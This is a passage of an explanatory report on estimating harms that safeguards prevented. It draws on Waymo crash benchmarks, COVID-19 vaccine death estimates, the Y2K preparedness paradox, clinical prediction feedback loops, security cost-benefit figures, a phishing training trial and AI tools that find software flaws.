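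The reduction has stayed much the same as the fleet has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the same group of Waymo researchers, extended the work to 56.7 million miles. The largest benefit was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96% (95% interval 87 to 99) and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 91% (76 to 98). None of the 11 crash types became significantly more common.

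Waymo's latest figures show the same pattern. At human rates, its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. That difference accounts for nearly half of the 841 crashes avoided. The smallest reduction, 48%, is in front-to-rear crashes, probably because a careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has much less control over being hit from behind.

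The human rates come from police records and official estimates of traffic, which Waymo's researchers must adjust to make the comparison fair. They include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's own rate counts crashed Waymos, so comparing it with the human rate of 1.9 crashes would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

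Waymo also adjusts the human rate for under-reporting. Waymo must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury, but human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police-recorded injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the cars would have avoided 513 instead of 841. The reduction would still be 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and under-reporting probably varies between cities. Waymo does not apply it to serious injuries or airbag crashes, so those comparisons may understate the benefit.

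The researchers also give more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. This weighting has the largest effect in San Francisco, where the adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for about 498 of the 841 crashes avoided, although Waymo has driven more miles in Phoenix.

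### An independent comparison

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, accounted for under-reporting by removing minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. Its researchers read the description of each incident from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to the cars' expensive sensors.

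| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes compared | Any reported injury | Any worth reporting to the police |
| Human rate weighted towards Waymo's routes | Yes | No |
| Overall reduction (95% interval) | 82% (79 to 85) | 68% (60 to 75) |
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

Human drivers would have had about 203 such crashes over the 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 64, so they avoided about 139. Teoh and colleagues were sure that only 25 of the 64 were worth reporting and counted the other 39 as "maybe". Leaving out those 39 would raise the reduction to 88%.

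The researchers believe their count of Waymo's incidents is too high, but one of their own checks suggests otherwise. Across all companies' automated cars, they judged 159 incidents possibly worth reporting, but the incident reports mention police involvement in about 180, including 16% of those judged too minor. Police can attend a crash without recording it, so this doesn't prove the count was too low. If the count for Waymo were too low by the same proportion, the reduction would be 64% instead of 68%.

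The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, and much of the difference comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and found 1.27 police-recorded injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Under-reporting accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from weighting the rate towards dense neighbourhoods. Against a benchmark of 1.27, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be a reduction of only 47%, and its cars would have avoided about 49 injury crashes in San Francisco instead of 498. These figures understate the reduction, because they count all of Waymo's injury crashes, however minor, but only the human ones that police recorded. Even so, the choice of benchmark makes the number of crashes avoided much less certain than the narrow statistical intervals suggest.

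The studies agree much more closely on injuries overall. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, without adding unreported crashes to the human rate or weighting it by neighbourhood. Together, these results make it very likely that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver on the same kinds of road. The evidence is weaker for particular places and crash types. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, which gave a rate ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

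### Objections to the comparison

About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. A human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymos being empty. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Since crashes in which an airbag deployed fell as much as crashes with injuries, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction.

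The figure of 841 crashes avoided is right only if humans would otherwise have driven all of Waymo's miles. But a taxi drives extra miles between passengers, and some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, the expected number of injury crashes without Waymo would be 512, so the cars would have avoided 329. They would have caused a net increase in crashes only if less than 18% of their miles replaced human driving, which seems unlikely. The total number of crashes avoided is therefore uncertain, although the safety benefit per mile is fairly secure.

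Some confounding also remains. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo may do more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so it may also do more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Adjusting for either difference would require knowing how many miles humans drive on each kind of street and at each hour.

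Others object that average human driving is too low a standard. Streetsblog (2026), a publication that campaigns for safer streets, argued this when the IIHS study appeared. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that the average is the right baseline for measuring its effect on current roads, and points to comparisons with better drivers or cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. A sober professional driver would be a more demanding standard, but good data are scarce. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often as Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles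 in its pilot service.

The results also can't be extended to other companies, because no national rule requires them to publish their mileage. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes possibly worth reporting, but Teoh and colleagues did not calculate its crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of an automated fleet's crashes than of human drivers'. But it doesn't measure how often a fleet crashes, so a fleet that crashed ten times as often in the same mix would produce the same result.

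A crash rate also measures only crashes. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

### Fatal crashes and simulated rescues

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six in Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had half the human rate of fatal crashes, they would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If their rate were 80% lower, they would still need more than 300 million miles. A larger sample of human driving would hardly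 help, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of fatal crashes involving Waymos.

Simulation allows a comparison without waiting for real crashes to accumulate. In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every fatal crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the collisions when it replaced the other driver.

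Weather, roads and traffic don't confound this method, because the software is tested in the same situation the human faced. It also comes close to showing which individual crashes the software would have prevented. But it assumes that the reconstruction is accurate, that the software would perform on the road as it did in the simulation, and that other people would have behaved the same way up to the moment of danger. The perfect score is also partly a result of the design. Many fatal crashes start when someone speeds or drives drunk, and a car built to obey the speed limit removes that cause before the simulation begins.

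A more serious limitation is that the simulation starts from crashes that happened with human drivers (Y(0) = 1 in potential-outcomes notation), so it can identify crashes that the software would have prevented but none that it would have caused. If the software sometimes mistook a parked lorry for open road, the simulation might never reveal it. Mileage data would include any resulting crash, since Waymo has to report it. The two methods are more convincing together because they fail in different ways, but the simulation can't make up for the shortage of miles driven.

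### How many deaths did COVID-19 vaccines avert?

Epidemiologists have much more experience estimating prevented deaths, but their estimates still differ greatly when they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the intervention. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths in one year. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) gave a far lower figure for nearly four years. HealthDay (2025) reports the results from the version of the second paper published in a medical journal.

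| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 19.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Range | 19.1 to 20.4 million | 1.4 to 4.0 million |
| Doses per death averted | About 280 | 5,400 |

The difference in period makes the disagreement worse, because a longer period should include more averted deaths. But it helps explain the gap in doses per death averted. By 2022, most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection, so later doses could avert fewer deaths.

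Indirect protection explains part of the gap. A vaccine protects the person who receives it, but it can also protect everyone else by slowing the spread of the virus and keeping hospitals from overflowing. Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of the prevented deaths in their estimate, or 15.5 million, to direct protection. Removing indirect protection from their estimate would therefore close only about a quarter of the gap.

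The rest must come from the estimate of direct protection, which is roughly a product of four terms:

deaths averted directly = people vaccinated × share who would otherwise have caught the virus × share of infected people who die × vaccine effectiveness against death

The number of people who would have caught the virus without a vaccine is the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on what governments and individuals would have done. Watson and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to recorded deaths in 185 countries and territories, then removed the vaccines but left the virus's underlying tendency to spread as it was. In reality, many countries lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept the restrictions or brought them back as deaths rose. Some of the deaths in the estimate would then not have happened, and that part of the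 vaccines' benefit would have been fewer months of lockdown. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this but made no adjustment because they considered the response too difficult to predict.

Estimates of deaths averted also depend on how many people had caught the virus before they were vaccinated. Earlier infection gives some protection, so assuming more people were infected first lowers the estimate. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that 82% of the deaths averted were among people vaccinated before any infection.

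A lower fatality rate reduces the estimate of deaths averted in two ways. Each prevented infection saves fewer lives. In a model fitted to recorded deaths, more people must also have already been infected to produce those deaths, which leaves fewer without immunity. Watson and colleagues assumed the same relationship between age and fatality in every country, and found that higher fatality rates would increase the number of deaths averted. Ioannidis has long argued for lower fatality rates than many other epidemiologists use.

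Modest disagreements about each term can multiply into a large one. Suppose one analyst assumes that 60% of vaccinated people would otherwise have been infected, that 1% of infections are fatal and that the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths. Another assumes 30%, 0.5% and 60%. The second estimate is one-sixth of the first, enough to reduce an estimate of 15.5 million deaths prevented to 2.6 million. These values are invented, but they show that the two studies could differ this much without an obvious mistake in either.

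Watson and colleagues' interval of 19.1 to 20.4 million lives saved does not reflect this problem, because it covers only uncertainty within their model. When they fitted the same model to officially reported deaths instead of estimates of all excess deaths, the result fell to 14.4 million, well outside the interval. Ioannidis dismissed the early estimates as based on "2021 speculations", according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. But his group's estimate also depends on assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. It is safe to conclude that vaccines saved more than a million lives, but whether the estimate is three million or fifteen million depends heavily on those assumptions.

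### What chatbot safeguards would need

To apply these methods to a chatbot's safeguards, researchers would first need a record of the harm. Waymo's cars detect collisions with their own sensors, and the law requires the company to report them. Nobody keeps a similar record of poisonings or frauds in which a chatbot helped. A fraud victim usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the message that deceived them.

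Researchers could use general records instead, such as all frauds reported to the police, but the effect of one safeguard would be hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot plays a part in 1,000 of the 100,000 frauds reported in a country each year, and a new filter prevents half of those 1,000. Reports would fall by 500, or 0.5%. The number of reports can easily vary by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

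Comparisons for AI would also need a denominator that measures exposure as accurately as miles driven do for cars. Frauds per million conversations, like prevalence, would fall if harmless use grew, even if the number of frauds stayed the same. Frauds per criminal user would be more informative, but nobody knows how many criminal users there are.

The hardest part of these comparisons may be finding a comparable group without the safeguard. People who use a chatbot with no safeguards are a poor comparison, because some of them chose it to do harm. A company could introduce a filter in some countries several months before others and use difference-in-differences, if users couldn't easily evade the filter by disguising their location. A bank can measure the effect of an AI fraud detector much more easily, because it records its customers' losses, knows how many payments they make, and can introduce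 the detector in one region at a time.

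## Records in which the harm did not happen

The comparisons in the last section need some harm to count, such as Waymo's crashes. But some of the harms that worry AI developers most, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, have never happened as far as anyone knows. Safeguards may have prevented them, or the danger may never have been as great as people feared.

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding that preventive measures were unnecessary because the harm they prevented did not happen. The better the measures work, the less evidence remains that they were needed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people called this the prevention paradox, but that term refers to a different idea, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981.

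### Small benefits for many people

Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, where the risk rises from 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 to 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. Mothers under 30 still had 51% of the affected babies, because they had 78% of all babies. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, found the same pattern for dementia over 29 years. Most cases occurred in people at normal risk, and most people at high risk did not develop dementia.

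A measure that helps everybody slightly can prevent more cases than one that helps only those in most danger. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice. Its developer could add a strict check for seriously ill users that would prevent 80% of their injuries, or a milder check for everyone that would prevent 30% of all injuries.

| Users | Yearly risk of injury | Injuries with no check | Prevented by strict check | Prevented by mild check |
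|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 seriously ill | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| 10 million others | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | | 600 | 80 | 180 |

The mild check prevents more than twice as many injuries as the strict check. But it has to cover about 67,000 of the healthier users for a year to prevent one injury, whereas the strict check has to cover 1,250 ill users. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* notes that the number needed to treat captures Rose's paradox, because it is lower where the harm is more common.

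When each person benefits this little, a small side effect can cancel the benefit. If the mild check also blocks good advice, and this injures more than one in 67,000 of the healthier users, those users would be safer without the check. Rose gave the example of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved in a large trial, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year.

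Rose's argument applies only where the many people at low risk account for most of the harm. Linder and colleagues suggested that a few skilled attackers do most of the damage in computer security. If so, measures aimed at those attackers could prevent more harm than a mild filter applied to everyone.

### The year 2000 bug

The best-known dispute over the preparedness paradox concerns the year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could have read "00" as 1900 or stopped working when 2000 arrived. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says the United States spent an estimated $100 billion on Y2K. The committee learned of hundreds of failures, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption.

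Critics who thought the money was wasted could point to other countries. Many that spent far less than the United States also had few problems, according to Nextgov (1999). The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 the committee was particularly concerned about China, Russia and Italy. Russia's defence ministry had decided it lacked the time to check every line of code. The committee later found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

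One reply is that these countries had less to repair. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work under United Nations auspices, adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems. Adjusted spending still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center argued that the real differences in spending were much smaller than they appeared. But the number of automated systems can't explain the 159-fold gap, because the center had already adjusted for that number.

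A better reply is that late starters benefited from repairs made elsewhere. In 1996, estimates put the cost of repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected it to exceed $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few cents. Early starters had also searched power plants, telephone systems and lifts for faulty chips and found serious risks in only a few places, so late starters could go straight to those. A country that started late might therefore have bought much the same protection for a small fraction of the price, and its low spending does not show that it was unprotected. Many organisations abroad also set their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby.

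Some failures probably went unreported too. The committee found that 32 countries had declared no incidents on an official website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. Its chairman, Senator Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But the 32 included Australia, Canada and Germany, so under-reporting doesn't show that poorly prepared countries suffered more.

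Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, offered a different defence in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). He argued that the boards of listed companies would never have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars. This is weak evidence, because the boards had seen the same alarming forecasts as the government, and the securities regulator was pressing them to disclose how ready they were.

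Part of the alarm about Y2K was clearly false. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips embedded in machinery to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Engineers could learn this in advance by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired system and seeing what broke, just as researchers can test a chatbot with a safeguard removed. Financial and payroll software was far more vulnerable because it used dates constantly, and repairing it very probably prevented serious disruption. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was necessary. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* noted in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had investigated since the committee's report.

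### Predictions that prevent what they predict

A successful warning can also look wrong afterwards. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Doctors see the alert and give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the hospital's records show a false alarm.

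Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment halves their risk.

| | If doctors ignore the alerts | If doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Cases among 900 other patients | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Recall | 80% | 67% |

The alerts spare 20 patients, but the model's precision appears to halve. If the treatment always worked, every alert would look like a false alarm. The fraud filters discussed earlier are an extreme case, since a blocked payment can never turn into a recorded fraud. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated models whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured recall was about 40% too low and measured precision about 65% too low.

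A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a useful model. It might also retrain the model on the new records, which would lead it to predict only a 20% risk for patients like the 100. If the model then stopped flagging them, doctors might stop treating them early and the risk would return to 40%. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation using 130,000 critical care admissions, in which retraining could make a model worse in this way. Preventing sepsis also prevents some deaths, so a successful sepsis model can distort the data used to train another model that predicts death.

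Good accuracy can be equally misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to predict how long cancer patients will live, and gives radiotherapy only to those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours are predicted to die sooner, so they go untreated, although their tumours respond best to radiotherapy. They die even sooner than before, and the model still appears to work well. The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model whose predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after doctors start using it has been no help, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

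Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, who warned in 2019 that such models would be "victims of their own success", suggested including treatments in the model as a correction. Ansari and colleagues object that this can make things worse, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients and a model may therefore learn that treatment raises the risk. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied to Lenert's group in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019) that the model should instead estimate each patient's risk "if we do not intervene". This is Y(0), the outcome without protection. Estimating it from ordinary records requires data on everything that affects both treatment and outcome.

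Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's groups both favour randomised trials like the second one at Penda, which compare patients' health instead of the model's accuracy. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented cases back. If the hospital treated none of the 100 flagged patients before and now treats them all, and treatment is known to cut their risk by 20 percentage points, the alerts prevent 0.2 × 100 = 20 cases. The corrected precision is (20 + 20)/100, or 40%. The method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but it can't measure the harm the alerts prevented, because that number is one of its inputs. If treatment cuts the risk by only 10 points, the corrected precision should be 30%.

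### What a run of quiet years can show

If a harm has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p, used in earlier sections, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For harms that can occur at any time, 3/n is also the upper limit on the average number per year after n years without one. Three years without an event are therefore compatible with an average of one event a year, although at that rate only about 5% of three-year periods would pass without one.

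Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. A disaster with a 0.3% chance of happening each year, similar to an expert estimate of epidemic risk in a later section, would happen about once in 333 years on average, and a century would pass without one 74% of the time. By the formula for the size of a trial, showing that a safeguard had halved this risk would take about 15,600 years of records without the safeguard and as many with it.

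A record without harm is even less useful for determining why no harm occurred. Suppose a safeguard has been in place for ten years without a disaster, and observers initially thought the following explanations were equally likely.

| Explanation | Yearly risk without safeguard | Yearly risk with it | Chance of ten quiet years | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard works | 3% | 0.3% | 97% | 36% |
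| The danger was a false alarm | 0.3% | 0.3% | 97% | 36% |
| The safeguard is useless | 3% | 3% | 74% | 28% |

The decade without the harm makes it slightly less likely that the danger was real and the safeguard useless. It provides no evidence about whether the safeguard worked or the danger was a false alarm, because the record would be the same either way. A person who falls for the preparedness paradox takes the ten years as proof of a false alarm.

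The opposite error is to credit every quiet year to the safeguard. Even if the safeguard works, it prevents a disaster in only 2.7 years out of 100 on average, since 97 would have been quiet anyway. A developer that counted each quiet year as a disaster prevented would overstate the number of disasters prevented about 37-fold. Too much confidence in a safeguard can also be dangerous. People who live behind a levee may think that floods can't reach them and build more houses there, so a flood that gets over the levee destroys more. Similarly, a company that credits its filter for years of good luck might put a more dangerous model behind it.

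### Telling prevention from a false alarm

To tell whether a safeguard prevented harm or the danger was never real, an analyst needs evidence that the two explanations predict differently. If the danger is real, places or periods with weaker measures should have more harm. A filter that fails for a week creates such a period, which an analyst can study as an interrupted time series. This works for common frauds, but a week without protection provides almost no evidence about a disaster expected once in 33 years. Unprotected places can also be hard to find, as with Y2K, because repairs made in one country can help another.

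Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner. If a laboratory records three a year, and one in 100 would normally become a disaster, the risk is about 3% a year even if no disaster has happened yet. Estimating the one-in-100 rate requires other data, such as records of accidents at similar laboratories. The count also depends on people's willingness to report. The Senate committee noted that companies had no incentive to disclose Y2K failures they could quietly fix.

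Some harms require several steps, and records may show how far somebody got before a safeguard stopped them. The hacker with stolen API keys had already broken into at least 14 organisations, so he clearly posed a real danger. A refused question about a virus is much weaker evidence of danger, because an attacker at that stage has not yet reached most of the steps where he could fail.

Predictions recorded beforehand help only if the competing explanations imply different outcomes. From September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center forecast few if any serious disruptions. It was right, but its forecast took the repairs into account, so the result was consistent with both a false alarm and a real danger that the repairs had averted. The Senate committee's fears about Russia and Italy were a better test, because it thought the measures there were weak. The breakdowns it feared did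 not happen, which suggests the danger was smaller than the committee had thought. In its final report, subtitled *Crisis Averted*, the committee attributed the result to late repairs, better contingency plans and the influence of multinational companies. All of these may well have helped, but the explanation would be more convincing if the committee had predicted their effect in September, since almost any failed forecast can be explained away afterwards.

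## Security metrics: expected loss and attacks that never came

Security managers have to justify their budgets every year, although most of the break-ins they pay to prevent would never have happened. They usually start by estimating the annual expected loss:

annual expected loss = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × loss per success

The last two terms are s and L in the accounting formula from the first section. The return on security spending compares the fall in expected loss with the price of the protection:

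return = (expected loss without it − expected loss with it − cost) / cost

*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) gives figures for an example. An information firm has about 0.015 data breaches a year, with a median loss of $170,000, and a $2,960 firewall (a filter on network traffic) is supposed to cut losses by 80%. The expected loss is 0.015 × $170,000 = $2,550 a year without the firewall and $510 with it. If the price is a yearly cost, the firm pays $2,960 to avoid $2,040 of expected losses, a return of −31%.

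Few security managers would scrap their firewalls over this result, and they would be right to keep them. The calculation uses the median loss, but an expected loss requires the mean, which is higher because a few breaches cost far more than the rest. If one breach in 20 cost $10 million and the others $170,000, the mean would be $661,500 and the return 168%. The baseline rate of 0.015 is also doubtful because it comes from real firms, many of which presumably had firewalls already. If all of them did, the rate without a firewall would be 0.075, and the return would be 245% even at the median loss.

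The chance of success matters just as much. Suppose the 0.015 breaches come from 1,500 attacks a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success. Only that chance varies in the table.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Breaches per year | Expected loss | Loss prevented | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | $255 | $204 | −93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.015 | $2,550 | $2,040 | −31% |
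| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | $25,500 | $20,400 | 589% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | $255,000 | $204,000 | 6,792% |

The firewall breaks even at about one in 69,000. Hardly any company knows its figure to within a factor of ten, so a manager could honestly reach the result in any of the first three rows.

A log of blocked attacks doesn't help measure prevented harm, because most attacks are automated and would fail anyway. A program that checks the network every hour for a flaw the company repaired years ago adds 8,760 blocks a year, but it would fail even without the firewall. Suppose the company also faces five skilled attackers a year, each with a 1% chance of success. All of the expected 0.05 breaches come from those five. If a second program starts running the same hourly check, the number of blocks doubles and the expected loss stays the same. A manager who multiplied the new count by last year's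 average chance of success would report twice the saving.

### What insurance claims show

Insurers have better data, because they know which of their customers lost money. Marsh McLennan, which owns a large insurance broker, matched cyber insurance claims with firms' answers to a security questionnaire in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Firms with automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and operating systems, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than firms without it.

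That comparison does not show that hardening prevents five out of six incidents, because firms chose whether to use it. Suppose that hardening has no effect, and that 500 careful firms each have a 2% yearly risk of a breach while 500 careless firms each have a 10% risk. Suppose also that 90% of the careful firms use hardening, but only 10% of the careless firms do.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
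|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hardening | 450 | 50 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Without hardening | 50 | 450 | 46 | 9.2% |

Firms with the useless control are 3.3 times less likely to have a breach. In reality, hardening very probably helps, but the claims can't show how much of the sixfold difference it causes.

Marsh McLennan's later results look like an example of this. Firms that regularly rehearse their breach response were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. Rehearsals may keep some incidents too small to count as material. But they mainly prepare staff for what happens after a break-in, so the firms that hold them are probably just more careful in general. Marsh McLennan's *Incident Response Planning Emerges as a Key Cybersecurity Control* (2025) also reports that, among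 firms that all require a second proof of identity at login, those whose method resists phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links) were 9% less likely to have a breach.

Which firms get cover and what they report can also bias the data. If insurers turn away firms without basic controls, the few that still get cover may be unusually safe in other ways, which would make the controls look less useful. Firms may also claim controls they don't have, which makes the groups with and without controls more alike and hides some of the benefit. But checking claims only after an incident can exaggerate the benefit. An insurer that audits a breached firm and finds no firewall will move it to the group without one, while firms that made the same false claim and had no breach stay in the group with firewalls. An insurer could avoid most of these problems by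 giving a control to a random half of the customers who lack it.

### A randomised trial of phishing training

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on phishing training, described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. The provider's security staff sent every employee a fake phishing email each month for eight months. Employees were randomly assigned to groups, which determined whether those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

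Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. After adjustment for the emails they had received and other differences, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% interval 5.0 to 13.7). The effect was small partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. In an earlier experiment, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for phishing.

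The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. If a company sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August, clicks would fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Some earlier studies without a control group reported larger benefits, and Ho and colleagues point out that less persuasive emails could explain them. Because click rates vary this much, a count of blocked emails is almost meaningless, since a filter that stops 1,000 emails might prevent 18 clicks or 308.

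The trial also has a smaller version of the insurers' problem. Employees who completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who were given such training but didn't finish it. They may have learned from the training, or people who finish training may be less likely to click anyway. Ho and colleagues think learning is the more likely explanation, because employees who completed the non-interactive pages did no better than those who didn't.

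Click rates do not measure breaches. Ho and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that 16% of successful breaches start with phishing. If training cut those breaches by 9.5%, total breaches would fall by about 1.5%, saving the firm in the firewall example $39 a year. This may overstate the benefit, because an attacker who writes to many employees may need only one click. If 10% of untrained employees and 8.3% of trained ones click, and each decides independently, training lowers the chance that at least one of 50 recipients clicks only from 99.5% to 98.7%.

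### Flaws that AI found before attackers used them

AI agents can also prevent break-ins by finding flaws in software so that people can fix them. Google's Big Sleep searches for flaws that the software's makers don't know about. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, reported that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in the popular database program SQLite that was "known only to threat actors", who were about to exploit it. Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt.

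According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but couldn't identify the flaw themselves. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used an AI agent, Big Sleep, to find it. Google wouldn't say who the attackers were or what the clues were, so outsiders can't check the account. If it is accurate, somebody had found the flaw and meant to use it, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. But human researchers with the same clues might have found the flaw a few days later, and Google didn't estimate how many systems the attackers would have reached.

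Anthropic's Project Glasswing works on a much larger scale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so that they could secure their own software. By May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical.

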